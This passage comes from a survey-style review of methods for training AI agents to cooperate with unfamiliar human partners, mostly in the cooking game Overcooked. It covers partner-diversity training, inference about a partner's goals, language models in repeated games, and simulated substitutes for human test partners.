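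As an invented example with the same payoffs, suppose a third of the partners make the efficient move 10 percent of the time, a third 50 percent and a third always. An agent that can't tell them apart averages 4.73 by relying on everyone and 5 by always working alone. If it can recognise the reliable partners from their first few moves, it relies only on them, works alone otherwise and averages 6. Strouse and colleagues gave their agents a memory, which makes such recognition possible.

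They also trained a version with only the finished partners. The table shows average deliveries per game with partners new to both versions.

| Test partner | All three stages | Finished partners only |
|---|---|---|
| Model of human play | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

Training with the less skilled partners helped most when the test partner was unskilled too, but it also more than doubled the score with the model of human play. Varying the design of the partners' networks gave no further improvement.

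In the human study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games of *Overcooked*, with agents and kitchens in random order. They delivered more soup with the Fictitious Co-Play agent than with agents trained by self-play, by population-based training or with a model that imitates human play (p < .001 for each). They also preferred it to each of the others (p < .05). Leaving the less skilled partners out of its training also lowered the score with people (p < .001).

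The recordings suggest some reasons. The new agent moved more than the others in all but one kitchen, probably because it and the person blocked each other less. It also used both pots about equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly preferred one. One participant said that some partners "seemed to know they needed to move around me".

### Making partners more different

Different random starting points don't guarantee different partners, so several methods directly reward differences between partners. Li and colleagues describe two. TrajeDi encourages the members of a population to play out their games differently. Maximum Entropy Population-based training, or MEP, adds a bonus for more varied choices across the population, then gives the final agent extra practice with the partners it has the most trouble working with.

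Partners can act differently without needing anything different from the agent. One cook may step left before fetching an onion while another steps right, yet both will fill the same pot next. A method called LIPO therefore looks for partners that cannot work with each other. Each member of the population tries to score well with a copy of itself and badly with the other members. In simplified form, member *i* maximises

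*J*(π*ᵢ*, π*ᵢ*) − *J*(π*ᵢ*, π*ⱼ*)

where *j* is another member. If both pull lever 4, this comes to 1 − 1 = 0. If *i* moves to lever 7, it comes to 1 − 0 = 1. The population therefore spreads out over the levers, whereas the ordinary population in the earlier example all ended up on one.

But an agent can also score badly with others by sabotaging them. It could cooperate with a copy of itself but block the way to the pot when a partner behaves differently. This makes it incompatible with the others, but practising with it teaches another agent little about people. A later method, CoMeDi, adds a safeguard against sabotage.

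Zhang and colleagues measured how much the agents in such populations differ, using a score that is 0 when two agents make the same choices. Across five kitchens, the average score was 0.429 for CoMeDi, 0.336 for MEP and 0.309 for Fictitious Co-Play. But a population with a high average can still have less variety than its size suggests, because some of its agents may be nearly identical. In the Forced Coordination kitchen, the two most similar MEP agents had a score of only 0.005.

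Li and colleagues' method, COLE, records how well each pair of agents in a population scores together. It trains each new agent it adds with more weight on partners that are hard to work with. In a study with 130 people, participants preferred COLE to other agents on several measures, including how well they understood its intentions and how much it contributed.

### Generating new partners

A fixed population contains only the partners that somebody trained. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, used a model that can produce new ones. Its encoder turns a recorded game into a list of 16 numbers, *z*, that summarise how a player behaved. Its decoder takes *z* and the game so far and predicts the player's next action. Training maximises

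average of Σ*ₜ* log *P*(*aₜ* | *z*, game so far) − *β* × KL(*q*(*z* | game) ‖ *N*(0, 1))

where *aₜ* is the player's action at step *t* and *q* is the encoder's estimate of *z*. The first part rewards accurate predictions. KL measures how far the estimate is from *N*(0, 1), a standard bell curve for each number, and *β* sets how much that distance counts. The second part keeps the lists for different players close enough together that a random list between them also produces a plausible player. In each practice game, the agent meets a partner made from a newly drawn *z*.

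Liang and colleagues tested nine agents with 80 people in one-minute games. They used Counter Circuit and a harder version, Multi-strategy Counter, where players can make onion or tomato soup and a wrong ingredient can ruin the dish. Each row of the table compares practicing with the original partners to practicing with partners generated from their games.

| Source of partners | Counter Circuit: original | Counter Circuit: generated | Multi-strategy Counter: original | Multi-strategy Counter: generated |
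|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play | 26 | 58 | 34 | 65 |
| CoMeDi | 57 | 72 | 27 | 35 |
| MEP | 76 | 81 | 64 | 88 |
| Clone of human play | 54 | 60 | 85 | 78 |

Generated partners raised the average in seven of the eight comparisons, and Liang and colleagues report six of these gains as significant. They may have overstated the certainty, because some of their p-values are as small as 10⁻¹¹³, which looks impossible with 80 people who met each agent about once. The analysis probably treated repeated measurements from the same person as independent.

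The CoMeDi row shows that a generative model can generate partners that fall between known ones, but is unlikely to produce a strategy that none of them used. In Multi-strategy Counter, a partner making onion soup and one making tomato soup can spoil each other's dishes beyond repair. CoMeDi's training disfavours such combinations, so its population never used tomatoes, and neither did the partners produced by the generative model, which learned from that population's games.

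### Training in many kitchens

An agent can also meet varied situations while its partner remains a copy of itself. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, trained self-play agents in kitchens from a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ layouts. The goal was to maximise

average over *m* of *J*(π, π; *m*)

where *m* is a kitchen. In a single kitchen, an agent can succeed by learning "go to the third square from the left". When the onions and pots move, it has to learn what to do with them. It also needs a memory to adapt during a game. In a simpler test game, agents without memory never earned a positive reward.

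The human study used two kitchens, Counter Circuit and Coordination Ring, with 40 people in each. The agents trained in many kitchens had never practised in these two, but they scored higher than Fictitious Co-Play agents that had (p < .001). They scored lower than E3T agents, which had also practised in the test kitchens. E3T makes the training partner act at random some of the time and trains the agent to predict the partner's actions.

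People still rated the agents trained in many kitchens as the most adaptive and least frustrating, and collided with them least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that these agents give way to people even when those people have poor plans, which would explain both the good ratings and the lower scores.

The kitchens the agents had never practised in were only partly new. The generator reused the walls of the five standard kitchens and varied the orientation and the positions of the equipment, so the agents were in familiar rooms with the onions, plates, pots and counters in new places. This is still a hard test, because Fictitious Co-Play and E3T agents scored zero in 100 newly generated kitchens. But it doesn't show that an agent could work in a room with a completely different shape.

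### Was the 2019 conjecture right?

Carroll and colleagues conjectured that practice in many kitchens might make self-play viable, and Jha and colleagues' results with human partners support much of that conjecture. In the two kitchens, self-play agents trained without human data or a population of partners outscored agents trained with a leading population method.

Other tests show that some private conventions remain. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) paired agents with copies of themselves and with agents trained separately. The table shows the average scores.

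| Kitchen | One kitchen: with a copy | One kitchen: with a stranger | Many kitchens: with a copy | Many kitchens: with a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | 158 | 32 | 82 | 52 |
| Coordination Ring | 287 | 41 | 203 | 175 |
| Cramped Room | 253 | 187 | 221 | 219 |
| Forced Coordination | 200 | 10 | 112 | 81 |

Practice in many kitchens raised agents' scores with strangers in every kitchen, but it lowered their scores with copies of themselves. In three kitchens, they still scored about 30 points lower with strangers than with copies. Results from Jha and colleagues' simple test game suggest that coordinating with strangers gets harder as the number of possible conventions grows. Their agents reached 0.931 of the maximum with strangers when there were two ways to coordinate, but only 0.404 when there were four. A population method did worse with four, reaching 0.251.

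Jha and colleagues also tried varying the partners, but adding E3T's random partner to their training lowered the score with strangers in the five standard kitchens from 131 to 28. They think the combination needs larger networks and longer training.

Zhang and colleagues trained an agent to work with people without human data in 2026. They first trained a population of self-play agents, each in many kitchens, and saved copies at early, middle and late stages of training. They then trained a new agent with these frozen copies as partners, also in many kitchens. The new agent also had to predict what the kitchen would look like one step later, which depends partly on what the partner does. When trained without this prediction task, the agent did clearly worse with partners it hadn't trained with.

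In their study, 73 people each played with six agents in random order, in either Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. The new agent scored significantly higher than all the others, including the agent that had practised in many kitchens with only a copy of itself. People also rated it as more adaptable, less frustrating and less often in the way. Self-play in many kitchens therefore produces a usable partner for people, but practising with different partners produces a better one.

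### Blocking parts of a kitchen

Kang and colleagues get some of the benefit of varied kitchens without building any. They pick situations from earlier practice games, such as a cook standing in a certain corner, and train a partner that loses reward for getting into them. In its simplest form, the partner's reward at each step is

*R* − *α* if the new situation is blocked, and *R* otherwise

where *R* is the normal reward and *α* is the penalty. In practice, the penalty also applies to similar situations and shrinks with distance. The partner learns to make soup by a different route, as if there were an obstacle in the way. The agent itself never receives the penalty. It spends half of its practice games with these partners and half with copies of itself.

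Blocking the only place to pick up a plate would make the partner useless. The algorithm therefore estimates Δ*V*, the reward lost by blocking a situation, and picks situations to block with probability proportional to exp(−*β*Δ*V*). It raises *β* from 0 to 1 during training. At first every situation is equally likely to be blocked, but by the end a situation with a Δ*V* of 3 is only about 5 percent as likely to be blocked as one with a Δ*V* of 0.

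With strangers, the resulting agents averaged 168 in Counter Circuit and 316 in Coordination Ring, while the best scores of any other method Kang and colleagues tested were 107 and 175. The score in Counter Circuit fell to 38 without the blocked partners and to 69 without the copies, so the agent needs both.

Forty people then played one-minute games in all five standard kitchens. The agents trained with blocked partners had the highest scores in every kitchen (p < .001). They also had the fewest collisions per delivery and the best ratings for smooth teamwork. Kang and colleagues tuned their method's settings for each environment but followed the published versions of the other methods, which may explain part of the lead. Neither they nor Zhang and colleagues tested the other group's agent, so it is unclear which works better with people.

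### Does variety among optimisers include people?

The practice partners in these methods are all reward maximisers or partly trained versions of them. The blocked partners maximise a slightly different reward. A designer could train thousands of such partners without producing one that stops at the first acceptable option or avoids a good gamble, so the agent might still be unprepared for a human partner. Strouse and colleagues accept a version of this objection, writing that their method may produce poor partners if the reward does not match how people approach a task.

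One reply is that a practice partner doesn't have to share a person's reasons, as long as it puts the agent in the same situations. People in Strouse and colleagues' study rarely moved. Self-play agents aren't used to such partners, but Fictitious Co-Play agents had trained with some, because their pool included untrained partners. Similarly, the agent has to fetch the onion whether its partner is a half-trained cook who hasn't learned to fetch it first or a satisficer who reaches for the nearest plate.

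This works less well when the agent has to predict its partner's next move. An untrained cook moves almost at random, while the satisficer will go for whatever is in reach. Blocked partners avoid the same spot every time, so they are a better match for people with fixed habits. The *Lunar Lander* partners described earlier also cover delays.

Studies with human participants give a more direct answer, but their results conflict on how much human data helps. In Strouse and colleagues' study of 114 participants, Fictitious Co-Play beat an agent that had practised with a clone of human play. In Liang and colleagues' study of 80, the clone-trained agent scored 54 and 85 in the two kitchens, while Fictitious Co-Play scored 26 and 34. Strouse and colleagues used 96 practice partners and trained their clone on half of five recorded games per kitchen. Liang and colleagues used 24 partners, and for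 Counter Circuit they had the 15 games that Carroll and colleagues had recorded. Each study gave its winning method more training material than the other study did, so neither settles whether human data is necessary.

In a fairer comparison, Liang and colleagues took the generative model they had trained on MEP's simulated partners, adjusted it with a small number of human games, and drew new partners from around the average *z* of those games. The agent that practised with these new partners scored 91 in Counter Circuit and 93 in Multi-strategy Counter when playing with people. The agent that had practised with generated MEP partners and no human data scored 81 and 88.

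Human data added about 12 percent in one kitchen and 5 percent in the other. Based on the reported standard errors, the first gain is probably real, but the second could be chance. Liang and colleagues write that their best agent beat the most competitive earlier methods by 60 and 43 percent, but in their table it beat the strongest earlier method in each kitchen by 20 and 9 percent.

In these kitchens, an agent trained without human data can learn most of what it needs to work with people if its simulated partners are good enough. Human data seems to matter more when there are more strategies to choose from. The simple clone did worse than MEP's original population in Counter Circuit, but much better in Multi-strategy Counter. Some human recordings show players using tomatoes, a strategy that a simulated population has to discover for itself.

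Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence that differences among simulated partners overlap with differences among people. They trained a simple classifier to tell from their agent's memory whether its AI partner came from an early, middle or late stage of training, then applied it to games with people. The people it classed as late-stage partners reported the most experience with *Overcooked* on average, though the relationship was loose.

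The agent also uses this information. In one Coordination Ring situation, the top pot needs one more onion and the right-hand pot needs two. With a well-trained partner, the agent usually drops its onion in the right-hand pot, which is closer, and leaves the partner to add the last one. With a poorly trained partner, it tends to use the top pot instead, to make sure of one soup. In the payoff table, this kind of caution is the better choice when *q* is low.

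But stages of training differ mainly in skill, and people with the same skill can decide differently. A cautious expert may pause as often as a beginner, and an agent that has only learned to recognise skill could mistake one for the other. None of these studies measured how participants make decisions, so a high average score could hide poor results with people who are unusually cautious or slow.

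## Does reasoning about the partner's mind during play help?

An agent might adapt better to an unfamiliar partner if it could work out during play what that partner is trying to do. Researchers have tried to give agents this ability by programming it in, training networks to predict others, and prompting language models.

### Bayes' rule over sub-tasks

The usual way to program it in is to treat the partner's goal as unknown and each action as evidence about it. After the partner has taken actions *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on, the probability that the partner is pursuing goal *g* is proportional to

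*P*(*g*) × *P*(*a*₁ | *g*) × *P*(*a*₂ | *g*) × …

*P*(*g*) is the prior, which is the probability of the goal before the partner has done anything. *P*(*a* | *g*) is the probability that someone pursuing that goal would take the action, and it usually comes from the noisy-rationality formula. In *Too many cooks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) applied this rule to a version of *Overcooked* with recipes such as salad. The goals are sub-tasks such as chopping a tomato, and the prior is higher for sub-tasks that take less time.

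Here is an invented example in the same style. A cook is six steps from the onions, which are to the left, and three steps from the plates, which are to the right. If the prior is inversely proportional to distance, the cook wants an onion with probability 1/3 and a plate with probability 2/3. The cook then takes one step to the left. For someone who wants an onion, this leaves five steps to go, and a step to the right would have left seven, so left is better by two steps. With *β* at 1, such a person steps left with probability *e*²/(*e*² + 1), or 0.88. Someone who wants a plate does so with probability 0.12. Bayes' rule gives

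*P*(onion | left) = (1/3 × 0.88) / (1/3 × 0.88 + 2/3 × 0.12) = 0.79

One step has raised the probability of the onion from 33 to 79 percent.

### People who wander or change their minds

The size of that jump depends on *β*, which sets how rational the agent assumes the cook to be.

| *β* | How often the agent expects a step the wrong way | Probability of the onion after one step left |
|---|---|---|
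| 0.5 | 27% | 58% |
| 1 | 12% | 79% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 99.5% |

Suppose the cook steps the wrong way one time in five, perhaps to look around or to let the agent past. A step left is then four times as likely from someone who wants an onion as from someone who wants a plate, and the correct probability that the cook wants an onion is 67 percent. An agent with *β* at 3 is almost certain of it. Suppose also that relying on the partner earns 8 or 1, as before, but working alone earns 7. Relying on the cook to fetch the onion is worth about 5.7, but the overconfident agent calculates nearly 8, so it relies on the cook when working alone would be better.

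The formula also assumes that the goal never changes. If the cook takes four steps towards the onions and then turns back for a plate, each step back cancels the evidence from one earlier step. After three steps back, the agent with *β* at 3 still gives the onion a probability of 99.5 percent. Lowering *β* makes the agent less certain, but it still needs four steps back to return to the prior. Allowing for a change of plan does help. If the agent assumes the right error rate and a 10 percent chance that the cook switches goals between steps, the probability of the onion falls to 27 percent after two steps back.

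Wang and colleagues' agents return to their prior beliefs whenever somebody completes a sub-task or a new one becomes possible. People often change what they are doing at such moments, but these resets don't account for someone who changes plans partway through a sub-task, such as a player who turns back on the way to the onions.

Another weakness is that the agent has to explain every action by a goal on its list, so it will infer that a person who is wandering is heading for something. Adding "no particular goal" to the list would help. If that option has a prior of 20 percent and means stepping left or right at random, the agent with *β* at 3 gives the onion a probability of 72 percent after one step left, instead of 99.5 percent.

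### How much the updating adds

Wang and colleagues' agent considers every way of assigning the cooks to sub-tasks, including putting them all on the same one. It picks the most probable assignment and does its own part. The researchers compared it with four simpler agents in nine combinations of recipe and kitchen. The table shows the average number of steps needed to finish a dish, so lower is better. Each game lasted at most 100 steps.

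| Agent | Two cooks of this kind | Three cooks of this kind | Paired with a different kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed prior, updated during play | 35.3 | 34.5 | 48.3 |
| Informed prior, never updated | 37.6 | 41.3 | 50.0 |
| Uniform prior, updated during play | 50.4 | 56.8 | 48.8 |
| Never shares a sub-task | 71.6 | 67.2 | 62.5 |
| Ignores the other cooks | 71.1 | 75.9 | 63.4 |

With two cooks of the same kind, the prior mattered much more than updating. Removing the updates added about 2 steps, while replacing the informed prior with a uniform one added 15. With a different kind of partner, where inference ought to be most useful, updating saved less than 2 steps, and the standard errors are large enough that this could be chance.

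Updating helped more with three cooks. It also helped when the cooks could finish a salad in several orders but neither could make it alone. In that case, agents that never updated often got stuck, each holding an item that had to be combined with the other's.

None of these partners was a person. In a separate experiment, 45 people watched scenes of two agents cooking and judged which sub-task each was working on. The full model's inferences matched their judgements better than the simpler agents' inferences did. This suggests that the full model interprets actions much as a human onlooker does, but it never cooked with a partner whose actions were hard to interpret.

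### Modelling a partner who is modelling the agent

A human partner is also predicting the agent, so the agent could try to predict that prediction, and so on. Wang and colleagues stop this recursion early. When the cooks are on different sub-tasks, their agent predicts what the other cook would do if everyone else stood still, then plans its own best response, which is level 1 in level-k reasoning. When both cooks are on the same sub-task, the agent plans for both as if one person controlled them, then carries out its own half. This joint planning avoids the recursion, but it works only if the partner arrives at the same plan.

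Each further level of reasoning about the partner's mind multiplies the computation. Suppose the partner is a cook who might be following any of four plans. To predict the cook, the agent has to consider four possibilities. If it also considers which of four plans the cook thinks the agent is following, there are 16, and one more level makes 64. Each may need its own planning calculation, and the agent has to act several times a second, so designers usually stop after a level or two.

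Reasoning further isn't always better. When two cooks approach a gap that only one can pass through, a level-0 cook keeps walking. A level-1 cook expects this and waits. A level-2 cook expects the other to wait and walks. Two level-0 cooks or two level-2 cooks therefore collide, while two level-1 cooks both wait. The agent needs to be exactly one level above its partner, but the guessing-game experiments showed that a person's level in one task may be a poor guide to their level in another.

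### Networks that learn to predict others

The Bayesian method needs a designer to list the goals and supply a theory of how people pursue them. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a network to learn both from examples. One part of the network turns an agent's past games into a short list of numbers that describes its character. A second part summarises what the agent has done in the current game, and a third uses both summaries to predict the agent's next action. Training on many agents gives the network a prior, which it adjusts to each individual.

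One of their experiments is relevant to the cook who goes for the nearest plate. Simulated agents moved around a grid with four objects. Most had a favourite object, but a fifth were penalised so heavily for moving that they generally took whatever was closest. Given a game in which an agent made a long detour to an orange object, the network predicted that the agent would go for the orange object again from any starting point. If the agent had taken the nearest object instead, the network predicted that it would generally take a nearby one next time too. A single game with a detour was enough to identify the agent's favourite, because only an agent with a strong preference would make one.

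The network also passed a version of the Sally-Anne test, in which an object moves while someone isn't looking and an observer has to predict where that person will search for it. The same kind of prediction matters in a kitchen, where a person may walk to a pot without knowing that the agent has just emptied it.

The network's predictions were most accurate for the kind of agent it had trained on. A network trained only on near-perfect agents would therefore make inaccurate initial predictions about people. Training on a mixture of agents helped, but all the agents in these experiments were artificial, and the network only observed them and never had to use its predictions to cooperate.

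Later work suggests that an agent may not need a separate network for this. Mon-Williams and colleagues' agents learned to track a partner's speeds without one, and they also adapted when the partner changed. Halfway through some games, the researchers replaced a partner who was quick at preparing ingredients with one who was quick at serving. Soup production dropped, then recovered as the agent moved the new partner to serving.

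They also trained agents that could see only their own square and what they were holding, not their partners. With unfamiliar partners, these agents averaged 9.4 soups per game, compared with 5.8 for similar agents that had trained with only one partner and 1.1 for agents without memory. The partners were all simulated, though, and in the speed experiments the agent could assign the partner's job directly, whereas a person may refuse the job, misunderstand it or not notice the assignment.

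### Predicting the other player before choosing

Language models can often predict what a partner will do and still fail to act on the prediction. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) reports this for Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two players each choose football or ballet. If both choose football, one gets 10 points and the other 7. If both choose ballet, these payoffs are reversed, and if they choose differently, neither gets anything. People who play repeatedly often end up alternating between the two.

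GPT-4, a model from 2023, played ten rounds with a simple program that alternated between the two options. GPT-4 chose its own favourite every time, so the players matched in only half the rounds. GPT-4 earned 50 points and its partner 35, while taking turns would have earned each 85. Changing the wording, the payoffs or the story around the game made no difference.

When the researchers asked GPT-4 to predict its partner's next move, it predicted the alternation correctly from round 5, or from round 3 when it saw the same game as an outside observer. When they had it predict the partner's move before choosing its own, it began alternating from round 5 and matched its partner in 80 percent of rounds.

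The prompt also helped GPT-4 coordinate with people. Akata and colleagues recruited 195 participants, who played ten rounds of Battle of the Sexes and ten of the prisoner's dilemma without knowing whether their partner was human. All of them played with GPT-4, which used the prediction step with some participants but not with others. In Battle of the Sexes, the pairs coordinated more often and the participants earned more when GPT-4 predicted first (both p < .001). In the prisoner's dilemma, the players cooperated slightly more often (p = .01), but participants' scores did not change significantly. Participants were also more likely to think GPT-4 was human when it used the prediction step.

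The experiment with people compared only these two versions, so it doesn't show whether the prediction itself helped or whether any reasoning before the choice would have done the same. This matters for newer models, which usually reason before answering and may make such a prediction without a prompt.

An agent's model of its partner should allow for mistakes. In a prisoner's dilemma experiment, a simulated partner defected once and then cooperated in every later round, but GPT-4 never cooperated again. When the researchers told it that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, it started cooperating again. But when they told it exactly what the partner would do, it defected in every round, which earned it the most points. So a more accurate prediction makes an agent more cooperative only if its goal is for both players to do well.

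### A language model that describes its partner

A real-time game leaves less time for reasoning than a game with rounds. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, built an agent based on GPT-4o mini for a real-time game in which two cooks make burgers. The language model was too slow to choose every move, so hand-written rules controlled most of them, and the model adjusted the plan every 25 time steps. The agent also had a theory-of-mind module that the researchers could switch off. Every 75 steps, the module had the model read the history of the game and write a short description of the person's habits, with advice on adapting to them. In one description, the model wrote that the person seemed to put the most urgent orders first.

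Sixty-eight people played three games with the module on and three with it off, without being told what the difference was. Four groups differed in who could send messages: both partners, only the person, only the agent, or neither. The table shows the average of each person's best score.

| Who could send messages | Module off | Module on |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 163.8 | 165.0 |
| Only the agent | 168.5 | 169.7 |
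| Only the person | 175.6 | 168.5 |
| Neither | 177.2 | 180.8 |

The module made no significant difference to the score, which averaged about 171 with or without it, weighted by group size. But when the module was on, people agreed more strongly that the agent understood them (p < .001, d = 0.34, a small to medium effect). They mostly judged this by what the agent did, such as whether it avoided repeating their work. Most of those who could send messages sent fewer than one per game, and many found that messages added to their workload.

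Using each person's best score from three games may have hidden a benefit of inference. Inference should help most in the first games, before the person has learned the agent's habits, and the best game will often be a later one.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the module with a scripted teammate. The agent averaged 136 points over ten games with the module and 115.5 over ten games without it. They call this conclusive evidence that the module improves performance, but scores varied so much from game to game that a standard t-test gives a p-value of about .12. So it isn't clear that the module raised scores with any partner.

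### Methods from 2026

Two newer methods adapt to the partner during play, and both have been tested with people. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) deals with a partner who is often out of sight. In its burrito-making game, each player sees only a seven-by-seven square around their character. The paper's method, PIP, trains the agent to estimate where the partner is and soon will be. The agent also learns to predict which actions the partner will take over the next nine steps and which the partner will favour after that. The simulator supplies the correct answers during training, but during play the agent has only its own view.

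In the human study, 66 people each played with three agents. They averaged 476 points with PIP, 356 with an agent trained by Liang and colleagues' generative method, and 370 with a later variant of that method. Forty-eight ranked PIP first. But PIP both reasons about the partner during play and uses a better way of generating practice partners, and people never played with a version that had only one of these improvements. Tests with simulated partners in one kitchen separate the effects of the two.

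| Practice partners | Without predictions of the partner | With predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues' method | 163 | 183 |
| PIP's method | 182 | 249 |

The predictions added 20 points with the older practice partners, which could be due to chance, and 67 with the better ones. An agent seems to gain more from predicting its partner's actions if it has practised with partners that differ in ways that matter.

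Yang and colleagues also disabled the predictions in a finished agent. Its score fell most with the partners that spent the most time out of sight, which is good evidence that it was using the predictions. But the advantage over Liang and colleagues' method was no smaller when both agents could see the whole kitchen (256 to 143), so tracking hidden partners can't be the only reason for it. How the agent makes its predictions also matters. When the researchers trained the older agent to predict its partner's position and action as an extra task, its score fell from 163 to 89.

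The second method infers the partner's style less directly. Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026), in *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement*, give the agent five or six "skills", each a different way of playing. A higher-level policy remembers how the game has gone and chooses a skill to suit. To stop the skills from becoming alike, training adds a reward equal to

KL(actions under this skill ‖ actions averaged over all skills)

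With two equally common skills, one that always goes left and one that always goes right, this comes to ln 2, or 0.69. If both skills behave the same way, it is 0. The formula does not include the partner. It only makes the agent's own skills different, so the higher-level policy has to learn from the game's reward which skill suits which partner.

Twenty-four people played *Overcooked* with Ahmad and colleagues' agent and with an earlier agent that also chooses among skills. They scored more with the new agent in all five kitchens, for example 118 compared with 80 in Cramped Room. The paper reports improvements of 22 to 47 percent, but the averages it lists imply 30 to 75 percent, and it gives no standard errors for them. The new agent also beat Fictitious Co-Play in every kitchen, but this was tested only with simulated partners and a model of human play. People did not play with the Fictitious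 Co-Play agent, so the human study doesn't show whether switching between skills is better than one robust policy.

### When inference beats a robust policy

A robust policy does reasonably well with many partners without identifying any of them. Inferring what the partner is like improves on this only if the agent would then act differently. The earlier example of an agent that recognises reliable partners left out what the agent loses while finding out who they are. With the same payoffs of 8, 1 and 5, suppose that half of all partners always make the efficient move and half make it 10 percent of the time. The best fixed policy is to work alone and earn 5 per round. An agent that relies on its partner in the first round averages 4.85 in that round, a loss of 0.15. If it then relies only on partners who made the efficient move and works alone with the rest, it averages about 6.3 in each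 later round, a gain of about 1.3.

The agent would lose by testing a partner it will meet only once. It would also gain nothing from testing if working alone earned only 1.5, because relying on either kind of partner would then be best.

The two experiments here that gave people the same agent with and without explicit inference used Battle of the Sexes and the burger game, and inference raised scores only in Battle of the Sexes. Inference helps with a player who alternates in that game because no fixed choice suits that player, the pattern is visible within a few rounds, and more rounds remain in which to use it. In the burger game, the agent's rules were already sensible and people could adapt to them, so inferring the person's habits could add less.

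The inference also has to be good enough for reasoning about the partner to help. Wang and colleagues' agents did worse when they updated from a uniform prior than when they kept to a sensible first guess. An agent that expects near-perfect play can also become certain of the wrong goal, in which case a robust policy would be safer. An agent can get some of the benefits of both approaches by acting on its inference when the evidence is strong and using the robust policy otherwise, provided its confidence reflects how often people do something unexpected.

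## Can simulated people stand in for real ones in training and testing?

The only way to find out how often people do something unexpected is to watch them. This is slow and expensive, so most researchers train and rank agents with artificial partners and bring in people only at the end, if at all.

A simulated partner that decides differently from people can hide the mistake a test should find. Suppose an agent that relies on its partner gets 8 if the partner makes the efficient move and 1 if it doesn't, while an agent that works alone gets 5. Suppose also that the simulated partner makes the efficient move 90 percent of the time, but people make it only 40 percent of the time. An agent that always relies on its partner then averages 7.3 with the simulator and 3.8 with people, while one that always works alone averages 5 with both. Testing with the simulator would therefore favor the agent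 that does worse with people, and training with it would produce that agent.

### What the substitutes leave out

Researchers mostly use three substitutes for people: separately trained agents (as in cross-play), human proxies and, most recently, language models. They prompt the language model to act as a person, such as a customer who wants to return some shoes.

| What people do | Separately trained agents | Human proxy | Prompted language model |
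|---|---|---|---|
| Learn a partner's habits | Only with a memory | Not if it sees only the current state | Within a conversation, but not from one session to the next |
| Get tired or bored | No | Only if the recordings are long enough to show it | Only if the prompt asks for it |
| Change their plans | When the situation changes | At random | Yes, but not as often or for the same reasons |
| Differ from one another | In conventions and skill | Blended into one player | Less than people do |

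A simulated partner that can't learn makes an agent with odd but predictable habits look worse than it would with real people, who can learn those habits. Carroll and colleagues suspected that their own simulated partner had this effect.

A good cross-play score shows that an agent doesn't depend on private conventions, but not that it can follow human ones. For example, the *Hanabi* agents trained with extra randomness did well with agents they hadn't trained with, but badly with a bot that uses human conventions.

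### Choosing test partners with ZSC-Eval

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, tried to build better test partners without human data. They give each partner its own tastes by training it to maximise

*r* + *w*₁*φ*₁ + *w*₂*φ*₂ + …

where *r* is the game's reward, each *φ* records whether a certain event has happened, such as picking up a plate, and each *w* sets how much the partner likes or dislikes that event. Keeping *r* in the sum discourages sabotage. They also train an approximate best response to each partner.

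Wang and colleagues then select partners whose best responses differ, so that each needs something different from the agent. They count the events in each best response's games and search for the set of partners with the largest determinant of a similarity table. For two partners, if each list of counts *θ* is scaled to length 1, the determinant is

1 − (*θ*₁ · *θ*₂)²

This measure is 0 when the two best responses do the same things in the same proportions, and 1 when they have nothing in common. Half-trained versions of the selected partners add variety in skill.

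The agent's result with each partner is its score divided by the score of the best response to that partner. Suppose an agent scores 60 with a slow partner, where the best response scores 80, and 100 with a fast partner, where the best response scores 200. The agent does better with the slow partner (0.75) than with the fast one (0.5), even though its raw score with the slow partner is lower.

To check the method, the researchers ranked five training methods by their scores with people in two *Overcooked* kitchens, then ranked them again by their scores with artificial partners. The table shows how well the rankings agreed, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. The last two columns, calculated from the published ranks, leave out self-play because it came last in every ranking, and including it raises the agreement for every test.

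| Test partners | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit | Ring, without self-play | Circuit, without self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZSC-Eval | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Human proxy | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Self-play agents | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.40 | −0.80 |

In Counter Circuit, self-play agents were a poor test of how well a method would work with people. COLE ranked first and HSP fourth when tested with these agents, but people scored highest with HSP and did worse with COLE than with any method except self-play. The human proxy's results matched those of ZSC-Eval in one kitchen but not in the other, so its value as a test seems to depend on the kitchen.

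With only five methods and two kitchens, two methods with similar scores could swap places by chance. The test may also favour HSP, which trains agents with partners that have hidden reward functions, much like ZSC-Eval's. In Coordination Ring, ZSC-Eval ranked HSP second and people ranked it third. The test partners are also still optimisers, even if a reward for fetching plates leads one to fetch too many.

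### Language models as players

A language model can take on any role a prompt describes, which makes it an appealing source of varied partners. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested whether many copies of a model would choose as a group of people does. The two tests were the guessing game with the fraction 2/3 and a public goods game. In the public goods game, four players each receive 20 tokens per round for ten rounds and decide how many to put in a shared pot. Each token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to every player, so a player who contributes one loses 0.6 while the group as a whole gains 0.6. People typically contribute about half their tokens at first, then less as the game goes on.

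Teo used one family of models, Qwen 2.5, and tried every combination of five settings, 360 in all.

| Setting | Values tried | Effect in the public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | Six, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters | Larger models varied more at first and gave slightly less later |
| Temperature (randomness of the output) | Five | Higher temperatures gave more varied first choices |
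| Post-training | With or without | Post-trained models gave more at the start, the largest effect on first contributions |
| Wording of the prompt | Neutral, cooperative or competitive | No overall effect, though competitive wording made larger models give less |
| Numerical precision | Four or eight bits | None detected |

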